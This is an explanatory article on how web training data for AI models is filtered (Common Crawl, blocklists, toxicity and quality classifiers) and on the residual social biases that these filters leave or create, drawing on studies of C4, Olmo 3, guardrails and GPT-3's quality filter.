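# Residual bias in AI models trained on filtered web data

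## How web data is curated and what residual bias means

Residual bias is social bias that an AI model still shows after its developers have filtered its training data. It occurs in language models, which produce text, and in models that link images with text. Both learn from curated web data, which is text or captioned images that developers collect from the web and then filter, deduplicate and select. Even after heavy filtering, the models still link social groups with particular traits, jobs and dangers. Much of this bias remains because of what developers built the filters to catch.

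### Where the text comes from

Curation usually starts with Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Common Crawl says its archive goes back to 2008, exceeds 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), and gains a new crawl about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that one crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words and pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3.

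Common Crawl's archive is an unrepresentative sample of the web, with thin coverage of some groups even before developers filter it. The crawler chooses sites largely by harmonic centrality. To compute a site's score, one counts the links a reader would have to follow to reach it from each other site, then adds up the inverses of those counts. Well-linked sites score high and get more of their pages into the crawl. Baack points out that sites of digitally marginalized communities are therefore less likely to be included at all. Common Crawl's servers are in the United States, so sites that offer several languages may send the English version. Some large sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, block the crawler.

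Common Crawl also leaves hate speech in on purpose. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech in some country would want it included, and that sorting content is up to whoever uses the data. Developers therefore filter the data themselves, and they keep very little of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full count of how much data remains after filtering.

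| Stage of the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left (billions) | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 | 100% |
| After site lists, cleaning rules and the English filter | 38.7 | 15% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 | 5% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 | 4% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 4% |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 | 1% |

The last row makes the selection look harsher than it was, because successive crawls fetch many of the same pages again. But the reduction is large even when exact copies are excluded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, starts its count after exact copies have been removed. English web text then falls from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after near-copies are removed, to 14.9 trillion after cleaning rules, and to 6.7 trillion after quality classifiers.

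Very little of this removal has to do with offensive content. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the rules on page length alone removed 40% of the starting pool. The list of blocked sites, which covers spam and pornography, removed 0.9%.

### One page through the pipeline

A small-town newspaper's website might carry an 800-word feature on the night shift at the local hospital. The nurses in it are all women, whom the reporter calls "the girls", and the surgeon is a man. The only immigrants mentioned are two men whom police questioned about thefts from the car park. Few people would call the article itself hateful, but one of the readers' comments below it contains a slur and another contains an email address.

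Many pipelines begin with language identification. A small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in the wanted language, and the developer removes pages that score below a chosen cut-off. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb, a widely used public dataset, uses a cut-off of 0.65 for English. Olmo 3's developers chose the same value, but ran this check late because it was their slowest filter and the order of the filters doesn't affect which pages remain. The hospital feature passes easily because it is written in plain newspaper English.

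Next the developer checks the page's address against lists of unwanted sites, none of which includes a local newspaper. Baack traces the list behind RefinedWeb, another public dataset, to 4.6 million addresses that the University of Toulouse had gathered mainly to regulate internet use in schools. Olmo 3's developers reused banned words from the RefinedWeb and FineWeb lists.

The next step is rule-based cleaning, which discards pages that are very short, very long, full of symbols or repetitive, and deletes stray lines such as "read more" and "items in cart". The hospital page loses its menu and keeps the article and the comments. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a recent pipeline, sorts the web's undesirable data into two categories, neither of which concerns how a text portrays people. The first is noise, which such rules can remove, and the second is "semantically weak content", which usually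 takes a trained classifier to remove.

The next step is deduplication. The software first computes a short fingerprint of each page's text and deletes pages whose fingerprints match exactly. A second method, MinHash, estimates how many short phrases two pages share, so it catches copies that differ only in a header or footer. If the feature appears in nine monthly crawls and on a sister paper's site, only one copy stays. Deduplication also affects bias, because a model trained on a thousand copies of an article is trained on its portrayal of nurses a thousand times. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten training datasets, found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a large public text collection, were duplicates. Developers now deliberately restore some repetition. Beam's developers, for example, repeated the English web pages they rated best up to about twice.

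Those ratings come from quality classifiers, which score a page by how closely it resembles texts the developer has chosen as good, such as Wikipedia articles in some pipelines. Olmo 3's developers used forum explanations and chatbot conversations as their good examples, and split each of 24 topics into 20 quality tiers. A tidy newspaper feature would probably land in one of the better tiers. It might fail a stricter filter, such as the classifier used to select educational pages for FineWeb-Edu, which contains 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

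Developers differ most over toxic and sexual content. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a dedicated classifier for sensitive material, while *Olmo 3* includes no such classifier among the web-processing steps for which it gives removal counts. The hospital page has 800 mild words and one slur in a reader's comment, so a classifier may well give it a low toxicity score and keep it. A blocklist like the one used for Google's C4 dataset could remove the whole page because of that slur.

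Last, software looks for personal data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes replacing email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers with made-up ones, and the address in the comments here is replaced the same way. This step changes text but rarely removes a page. In the pipeline of *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, it removed almost no documents.

Unless a filter removes the feature because of the slur, it enters the training set much as the reporter wrote it, with women nursing, a man performing surgery and immigrants under suspicion. The filters have worked as intended. Developers mostly judge a filter by whether models trained on its output perform better. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) justifies its successive steps by gains on benchmark tasks, and Beam's developers accepted a change to the data if it let a model learn more from the same amount of computing without hurting later test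 results. A filter that strengthened a link between immigrants and crime could meet both standards unless the tests included one for bias.

### Pretraining and post-training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable. Olmo 3 was trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens this way. The model picks up reporters' habits by the same process as rules of grammar. If "she" follows "the nurse" more often than "he" does, the model's probabilities shift to match. In post-training, which uses far less data, developers give the model examples of good answers and reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer, so that it follows instructions and declines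 some requests. Baack writes that without such adaptation, a pretrained model is very likely to reproduce biased material from its data. Only tests of finished models can show how far post-training changes the underlying associations and how far it only changes what the model readily says.

### Four problems under one word

Even specialists use "bias" loosely. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained what was harmful, or to whom. Researchers had used "racial bias" to describe how text portrays people, as when word representations place African American names close to unpleasant words, and also how software treats writers, as when toxicity detectors rate tweets with features of African American English as more offensive. Researchers who study training data need to distinguish at least four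 such problems.

The most familiar kind of bias in web data is openly hateful content, such as slurs, threats and demeaning pornography. Because this content is visible on the page, a filter can in principle find it by checking each page on its own.

Skewed associations are harder to filter out because they exist only across many pages. An association is a statistical link, in data or in a model, between a social group and a trait, role or topic. One simple measure divides how often the trait comes up in passages about the group by how often it comes up in passages about people generally. A ratio of 1 means no association. In an invented example, 2% of all passages about people mention crime, as do 60 of the 1,000 passages about immigrants, so the ratio is 3. If a toxicity filter deletes ten hateful passages about immigrants and crime, 50 of the remaining 990 passages about immigrants mention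 crime, and the ratio drops to about 2.5. If a quality filter then discards 200 forum posts in which immigrants write about ordinary life, the figure becomes 50 of 790, and the ratio rises to about 3.2, higher than before any filtering. In general, a filter weakens an association only if it removes a larger share of the passages that link the group to the trait than of the other passages about the group.

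A stereotype is a generalization about a group that people or models apply to its members regardless of what those members are like. Associating nurses with women has a basis in fact, because most nurses are women, but assuming that a particular nurse must be a woman is stereotyping. Blodgett and colleagues use "stereotype" more narrowly, for negative generalizations.

Thin coverage means that a group rarely appears in the data, or appears in only a few roles. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) calls disproportionately low representation of a group "underrepresentation bias" and treats it separately from derogatory language. Developers can address thin coverage only by adding text or by no longer removing it, because there are no offending pages to delete.

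Finally, a model or a filter may handle one dialect worse than another. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the term "capability fairness" for the standard that a model should perform equally well across groups unless a difference is justified. A model trained on a dataset free of insults could still fall short of this standard.

Site lists and the removal of toxic and sexual content are the only steps in the pipeline aimed at any of these four problems, and both target openly offensive material. The target is often narrower still, since Baack found that filtering in popular datasets tends to concentrate on pornography. Language identification, cleaning rules, deduplication and quality scoring are meant to supply readable, varied and useful text, and the removal of personal data is meant to protect privacy. No standard step targets skewed associations, thin coverage or dialect,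 though several can affect all three by accident. The closest to an exception is RefinedWeb, whose developers left out quality classifiers and relied on site lists and simple rules. They argued that this avoided some of the damage that classifiers and crude blocklists can do to minorities.

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of harm that bias can cause. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, shows it in a worse light than others or erases it. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, describes erasure as the "omission or invisibility" of a group's language and experiences. A chatbot that makes every nurse in its stories a woman causes a mild representational harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly denies a group resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. Hiring software that ranks men lower for nursing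 posts causes this kind of harm.

The evidence on allocative and representational harms is uneven. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Two years later, *Characteristics of Harmful Text* still found that researchers rarely benchmarked real-world disparities arising from model-written text. Most studies of residual bias therefore observe associations or representational harms, and only infer that these lead to lost jobs and loans. That inference may be reasonable, but it needs its own evidence. Experiments on data and models can more directly address the earlier question of what a model still learns about groups of people after the offensive pages are removed.

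## Word lists and toxicity classifiers

Two kinds of filter target offensive text directly. A blocklist is a list of banned words, and the filtering software deletes every page (or, in some pipelines, every sentence) that contains one. A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for hateful, abusive or obscene language, and the developer deletes whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Both remove a lot of material that few people would want a model to learn from. They also remove harmless text, and some groups lose more of it than others.

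### How the two filters decide

The best-studied blocklist is the one used for C4, which Google built from the April 2019 crawl. According to Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the list was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "porn" and "sex" as well as slurs. Long pages are the most likely to be deleted because each extra word is another chance of a match. Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist deleted 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. Deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained.

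A toxicity classifier learns from examples instead. Researchers in these studies most often use Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which was trained on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to call the text toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*.

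Any threshold produces false positives, which are harmless texts that the filter deletes, and false negatives, which are toxic texts that it keeps. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Because toxic pages are rare, false positives can outnumber correct deletions even when the classifier is good. Suppose that 6,000 of a million pages are toxic, close to the 0.6% that Welbl and colleagues cite for C4. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of the toxic pages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would delete 5,400 toxic pages and 19,880 harmless ones. If its false-positive rate were 6% for harmless pages about one group, that group would lose harmless text at three times the rate of everyone else.

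The share of pages that a threshold removes also depends on what earlier filters have removed. Welbl and colleagues deleted C4 pages that scored above 0.2 and kept 85% of the dataset. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, set the threshold at 0.7 and kept almost the same share, 86%. They had started from a copy of C4 made without the blocklist, which left much more for the classifier to remove.

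### What the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues identified the pages the blocklist had deleted by comparing C4 with a copy that had gone through every filter except the blocklist. They sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

The researchers then searched for 22 patterns of identity mention, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "woman", and tested whether each appeared in the deleted pages more often than expected by chance. Words for sexual orientations were much more strongly associated with deletion than words for race and ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several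 of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. The mistaken deletions still matter for bias because they remove pages that show gay people in ordinary life.

Removal rates differed more by dialect. Dodge and colleagues labeled each page with its most likely dialect, using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

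A later check supports the direction of this result but casts doubt on what the 42% measures. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the comparison with the same dialect model and counted 447,032 African American English pages without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a fall of 37%. They also asked three native speakers to read some of the C4 pages. The readers found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts to which the model had given a probability of 50–60%, and in 23% of those to which it had given more than 90%. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The removal rates therefore describe pages whose vocabulary resembles that of tweets from Black neighborhoods, many of which contain no natural speech.

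However, the blocklist does remove some real speech. Using a separate tool that detects grammatical constructions, Deas and colleagues found that it lowered the frequency of every African American construction they looked for. The omission of "is", as in "he running", was the most common construction before filtering and had one of the largest declines. But the dialect was already scarce. Even in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, the model detected it in just 0.18% of pages. The blocklist worsened the shortage, but most of it arose earlier.

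### Newer filters on newer pages

C4's blocklist is now one method among many. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out. Some developers took text only from trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or collected pages that Reddit users had recommended. Others used word blocklists, lists of banned sites, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers or human reviewers. Some cited an internal safety policy but gave few details.

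Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of any such strategy for ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Most developers who did describe one had not released the code needed to reproduce it. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, covered the subject in one short paragraph about "heuristics and model-based classifiers". According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, developers published more about their filters around 2021 and have since shifted their attention to post-training. The two researchers also found few attempts to check how filters affect minorities. An exception was Dolma, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers had tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

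Outsiders can't measure most developers' filters, but they can run public filters on public pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from the August 2024 crawl. They used software to find people's names and match them to entries in Wikidata, a public database, which gave each person's gender and origin. The samples averaged 128,000 mentions each. The researchers used "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans. Five of their seven filters targeted offensive text, and each deleted any sentence containing a match.

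| Share of mentions deleted | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist (mostly sexual words) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (a list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (a classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

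The filters generally removed more mentions of women than of men, though Perspective API was close to even. Part of the difference is intended, since the occupation the filters deleted most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common occupations in the unfiltered sample. Other deletions look like mistakes, such as those triggered by "married to", the slur list's second most frequent match.

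The overall effect on the data was small. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, and the percentages in the table imply 21.2% after the C4 blocklist. Nearly all of the imbalance between men and women existed before filtering, at least for people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry. Wikidata has entries for far more men than women, so the 21.5% figure is not a clean measure of women's share of mentions on the web.

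The sentences flagged as toxic varied with the classifier. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective API 459. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. A developer who reports removing "toxic" text could therefore have removed quite different sentences, depending on the classifier.

### Transgender people and Central Americans

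*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) extended this work to guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. It tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from about 103,000 Common Crawl pages. The filters were the C4 blocklist, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier developed from posts in banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came out of an academic safety benchmark.

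The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). All three guardrails also flagged the transgender sentences more often, at about 1.5 to 1.8 times the rate for cisgender ones. The Hatebase list and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender sentences slightly less often than cisgender ones. The C4 blocklist also flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

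These rates are far higher than the 2–4% in the earlier experiment because Stranisci and colleagues computed them only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. They measure how often each filter was responsible for a flagged sentence, not how likely a sentence about a transgender person was to be flagged. A group can have a lower blocklist rate than another group and still have more of its sentences flagged. For example, in a hypothetical dataset with 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, filters might flag 10 sentences about group A, eight of them because of the blocklist, and 100 about group B, 50 of them because of the blocklist. The blocklist's rate would be 80% for group A and 50% for group B, although the filters flagged ten times as many sentences about group B.

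The three guardrails also don't provide independent confirmation, because to a fair extent they were responding to the same sexual vocabulary as the C4 blocklist. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was about 0.5 between the blocklist and each of MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 between the blocklist and Llama Guard. Other filters agreed with the guardrails much less.

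The most extreme figures are for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned them, against 26.2% for other regions, and the C4 blocklist flagged 99.3%. The paper doesn't give the number of Central American sentences, but there must have been at least 400, because the Hatebase list flagged 0.2% of them and even one flagged sentence in a smaller group would be a higher rate. A few websites could still have supplied most of these sentences.

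A bigger problem is that the researchers don't report which words matched for Central America. They found regional mentions by matching text against a list of countries and nationalities. Nearly all of the Central American sentences contained sexual vocabulary, while the slur list flagged almost none and Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. The researchers used a United Nations scheme that places Mexico in Central America, so one plausible explanation is that many of the sentences come from pornographic sites that use nationalities as labels. Another is that an ambiguous word is on both the nationality list and the sexual word list. If the first explanation is right, the figure reflects how the web portrays Central Americans, and deleting those sentences would weaken their association with pornography. Either way, the figure is poor evidence that filters penalize ordinary mentions of the region.

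Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, but an annotator wanted to keep the sentence for the sake of people with the condition.

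The researchers chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the systems disagreed, so doubtful cases are overrepresented and neither percentage is an error rate for filters in normal use. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because both wanted to keep most sentences, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 72%, and kappa was only 0.46. Their reasons also varied. In one case an annotator wanted to remove an advertisement for sexual services because it objectified sex workers, and in another an annotator wanted to keep a similar advertisement so that sex workers would not go unrepresented. The result is good evidence that filters flag many defensible sentences, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how many.

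To look for false negatives, the researchers ran MD-Judge on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, all from the same pages. It placed 2,948 of them, about 1%, in its category for toxic or demeaning content. Some of these are presumably insults that contain no banned word. But the students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged, so the 2,948 are better treated as candidates for missed hate speech than as a count of it.

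### What filtering does to the trained model

To test how filtering changes a model, Welbl and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained one version on all of C4 and the other three on C4 filtered with increasingly strict Perspective thresholds, the strictest of which kept 22% of the pages. They then gave each version the openings of sentences from the web and generated 25 continuations of each. For 44% of the harmless openings, the version trained on all of C4 produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 17% for the most strictly filtered version. Human raters also found the filtered versions less toxic.

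The researchers measured the drawbacks of filtering by loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A higher loss means worse prediction. The strictest filter raised loss by 7% on the least toxic pages and by 34% on the most toxic. Overall, the model trained with this filter predicted text about as well as one trained on unfiltered data with a third of the parameters.

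Filtering worsened predictions more for text by or about some groups than others. The unfiltered version already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, equivalent to choosing among about 250 and 120 equally likely tokens respectively. Filtering widened this gap and created new ones. The unfiltered version predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered versions did worse on the sentences about women. Filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which had been easier to predict than text about European Americans.

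A model that predicts a dialect badly doesn't necessarily produce toxic text when prompted in it. When Welbl and colleagues prompted models with tweets, human raters judged 11% of the unfiltered model's continuations toxic for African American English and 10% for White-aligned English. After the strictest filter, the figures were 2% and 4%. With 100 samples per setting, the differences between dialects are too small to be meaningful, but the fall for African American English is substantial. Perspective, however, still gave continuations of African American English tweets much higher toxicity scores than the others. The classifier had similar trouble with identity mentions. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that it scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay", and raters judged most high-scoring outputs from heavily detoxified models harmless.

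The likely cause is the labels that toxicity classifiers learn from. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of bias in these labels. Annotators who don't know African American English mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so words such as "Muslim" appear disproportionately in toxic comments. Xu and colleagues made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic after pretraining rather than by filtering its pretraining data. They either trained it further on clean comments or steered its output, and these methods disadvantaged the same groups. One steering method roughly doubled the model's uncertainty about harmless tweets in White-aligned English and quadrupled it for harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Since these methods share little except the labelled comments, the labels are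 a better explanation than any single technique.

Longpre and colleagues trained models of similar size and compared more filters. They also tested whether each model could recognize toxic text after some extra training for the task. The fourth column below gives the share of continuations that were toxic when the opening concerned gender, race or religion.

| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Change in toxic output | Toxic continuations on identity topics | Change in recognizing toxicity |
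|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 3.9% | – |
| Perspective above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | 3.1% | −0.9% |
| Perspective above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | 2.4% | −1.6% |
| Perspective above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | 1.8% | −1.8% |
| Perspective above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | 1.2% | −5.2% |
| C4 blocklist | 79% | −26% | 2.3% | −1.8% |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +16% | 4.8% | +1.4% |

The blocklist and the 0.7 threshold reduced toxic output by about the same amount, but the blocklist deleted about 50% more text. The models' ability to recognize toxicity worsened only slightly until the threshold dropped from 0.5 to 0.3. The decline still matters because platforms use language models to moderate what people post. Average accuracy on general questions also fell, by up to 2.7%, though Longpre and colleagues note that this may be only because the models had less training data.

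In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed that ambiguity by keeping the amount of C4 text fixed and adding posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25% of the training data. With more 4chan text, their 1-billion-parameter models got steadily better at recognizing toxicity, as Longpre and colleagues' results would suggest. Without intervention, the models also wrote more toxic text. But when the researchers steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from a direction linked with toxicity during generation, those trained on some 4chan posts wrote less toxic text than those trained on none. Li and colleagues explain that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to suppress toxicity without affecting them. The benefit reversed under strong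 steering once the share of 4chan text grew too large.

This result challenges the idea that cleaner data always gives a cleaner chatbot, but it depends on someone steering the model. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that post-training tends to bypass a model's capacity for toxic text without erasing it, and that the capacity is easy to restore. They take this as a reason to teach the model about toxicity thoroughly. A developer who plans to release a model for anyone to modify could just as reasonably take it as a reason to filter the training data.

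These models are also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, or fewer in the case of GPT-2. Li and colleagues trained theirs on at most 26 billion tokens, compared with nearly 6 trillion for Olmo 3. Several teams have found effects in the same direction across different datasets, but the size of the effects could be quite different in a current model.

This evidence strongly supports some filtering. At a threshold of 0.5, filtering cut toxic continuations on identity topics by more than half, with a small loss in recognition, and human raters also found filtered models less abusive. The harm to minority dialects and identity mentions comes largely from crude word lists, biased labels and very low thresholds, all of which developers can change. Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists, and Welbl and colleagues think that less biased classifiers might avoid much of the trade-off.

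Even a better classifier would score one page at a time, so it would leave in place associations that build up across inoffensive pages. Dodge and colleagues found such an association in C4 after all its filters had run. They first tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose pretraining used C4, on questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities. It linked "Jewish" with positive sentiment 67.1% of the time and "Arab" 37.0% of the time. The researchers then searched C4 for a possible source of this gap. In paragraphs containing "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, against 65.7% in paragraphs containing "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in C4's articles from the *New York Times*, and there was none in those from Al Jazeera. Two other lists of loaded words gave smaller gaps across C4 in the same direction, of 1.4 and 2.0 points. The researchers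 don't claim to have shown that the gap in the data caused the gap in the model.

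## Quality classifiers and whose writing they keep

Quality classifiers remove pages that are unlike the developer's examples of good pages, whether or not they are offensive, and can remove far more than a blocklist does. The classifier used to create FineWeb-Edu discarded about 92% of FineWeb, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu. When a filter removes that much, even a slight preference for some writers over others can change whose writing appears in the training data.

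### From good examples to a score

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is old but a useful example because OpenAI published the rule. The developers gathered good examples from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. They trained a classifier to tell these examples from unfiltered Common Crawl pages, then used it to score every crawled page from 0 to 1, where 1 means most like the good examples.

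Many developers keep every page that scores above a cut-off. OpenAI instead selected pages at random, giving higher-scoring pages a better chance, so that some pages unlike the good examples would get through. For each page, the software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, sets the distribution's parameter at 9, so a page with score *s* had a (2 − *s*)⁻⁹ chance of staying. That is about 42% for a page that scored 0.9 and about 0.3% for one that scored 0.1. A lower parameter makes the filter less strict. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same rule with a parameter of 3 and kept 24% of pages, where a parameter of 9 would have kept 6%.

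This procedure favors kinds of text that are more common among the good examples than on the web, and these aren't always the pages most like Wikipedia. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*), point out that an ideal classifier's score is *g*/(*g* + *w*), where *g* is how common a kind of text is among the good examples and *w* is how common it is on the web. Suppose that personal essays make up 2% of the good examples and 4% of the web, while legal commentary makes up 0.5% and 0.1%. The essays score 0.33 and the legal commentary 0.83, although essays are four times as common among the good examples. Writing that is common on the web can therefore get a low score even if the developer's chosen texts contain plenty of it.

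Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by training models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose. But for most sets of good examples, the strictest selections made models worse at predicting those examples, and for two sets the models did worse than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that the filter helps mainly by removing bad pages, and that its scores reflect style and subject more than any general notion of quality.

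### Student reporters and website owners

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues examined whose style and subjects the GPT-3 filter favors. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same kind of publication, and each newspaper's ZIP code links it to census data about the area.

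Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places scored higher. Each factor had a small effect when the researchers controlled for the others. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where homes cost twice as much, and one point higher if the school had four times as many students. Schools in wholly urban counties scored about seven points higher than those in wholly rural ones. But these advantages often occur together. By the same estimates, a school in a wholly urban county where half the adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher than a school a quarter of its size in a wholly rural county where a fifth have degrees and homes cost a quarter as much. Under OpenAI's lottery, a 12-point increase from 0.30 to 0.42 roughly doubles an article's chance of being kept, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

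All these factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter tracks wealth only weakly. Topic mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower. The comparison between schools did not control for topic, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what their students choose to cover.

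Gururangan and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with other people's judgements of quality, and found little agreement. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about the same as articles from reliable ones. For 12,100 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers, the correlation with the examiners' marks was 0.12, and the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below prize-winning nonfiction and below amateur fan fiction. The researchers acknowledge that none of these measures of quality is neutral either. But the news result is hard to excuse, since few developers would say that reliability doesn't matter in "high-quality" text.

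Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used software to extract the owners' occupations, interests and locations from that page, and scored another page from the same site. They tested six quality filters and four language identifiers to see whose pages remain if a developer keeps only the top-scoring 10%, and whose are removed if the developer drops only the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, every percentage below would be close to 10%.

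| Good examples used to train the filter | Share of pages in the top 10% | Share of pages in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Reddit-linked pages | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
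| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

Occupations score well when the filters' training examples of good writing cover them. Reddit users link to pages about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles on classical music. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five model-based quality filters, though the relationship was weak. The Wikipedia-trained filter also put about 20% of the pages of women who called themselves "momma" or "mama" in the bottom tenth. Some of this filtering is sensible, because a home inspector's site may be mostly advertising. But people who inspect houses, sew quilts and raise children still supply less of a model's data on those activities than their share of the web would suggest.

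Individuals' pages scored higher than organizations' pages on nearly every filter, even within the same topic. The researchers had predicted the opposite, since organizations have editors and budgets. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

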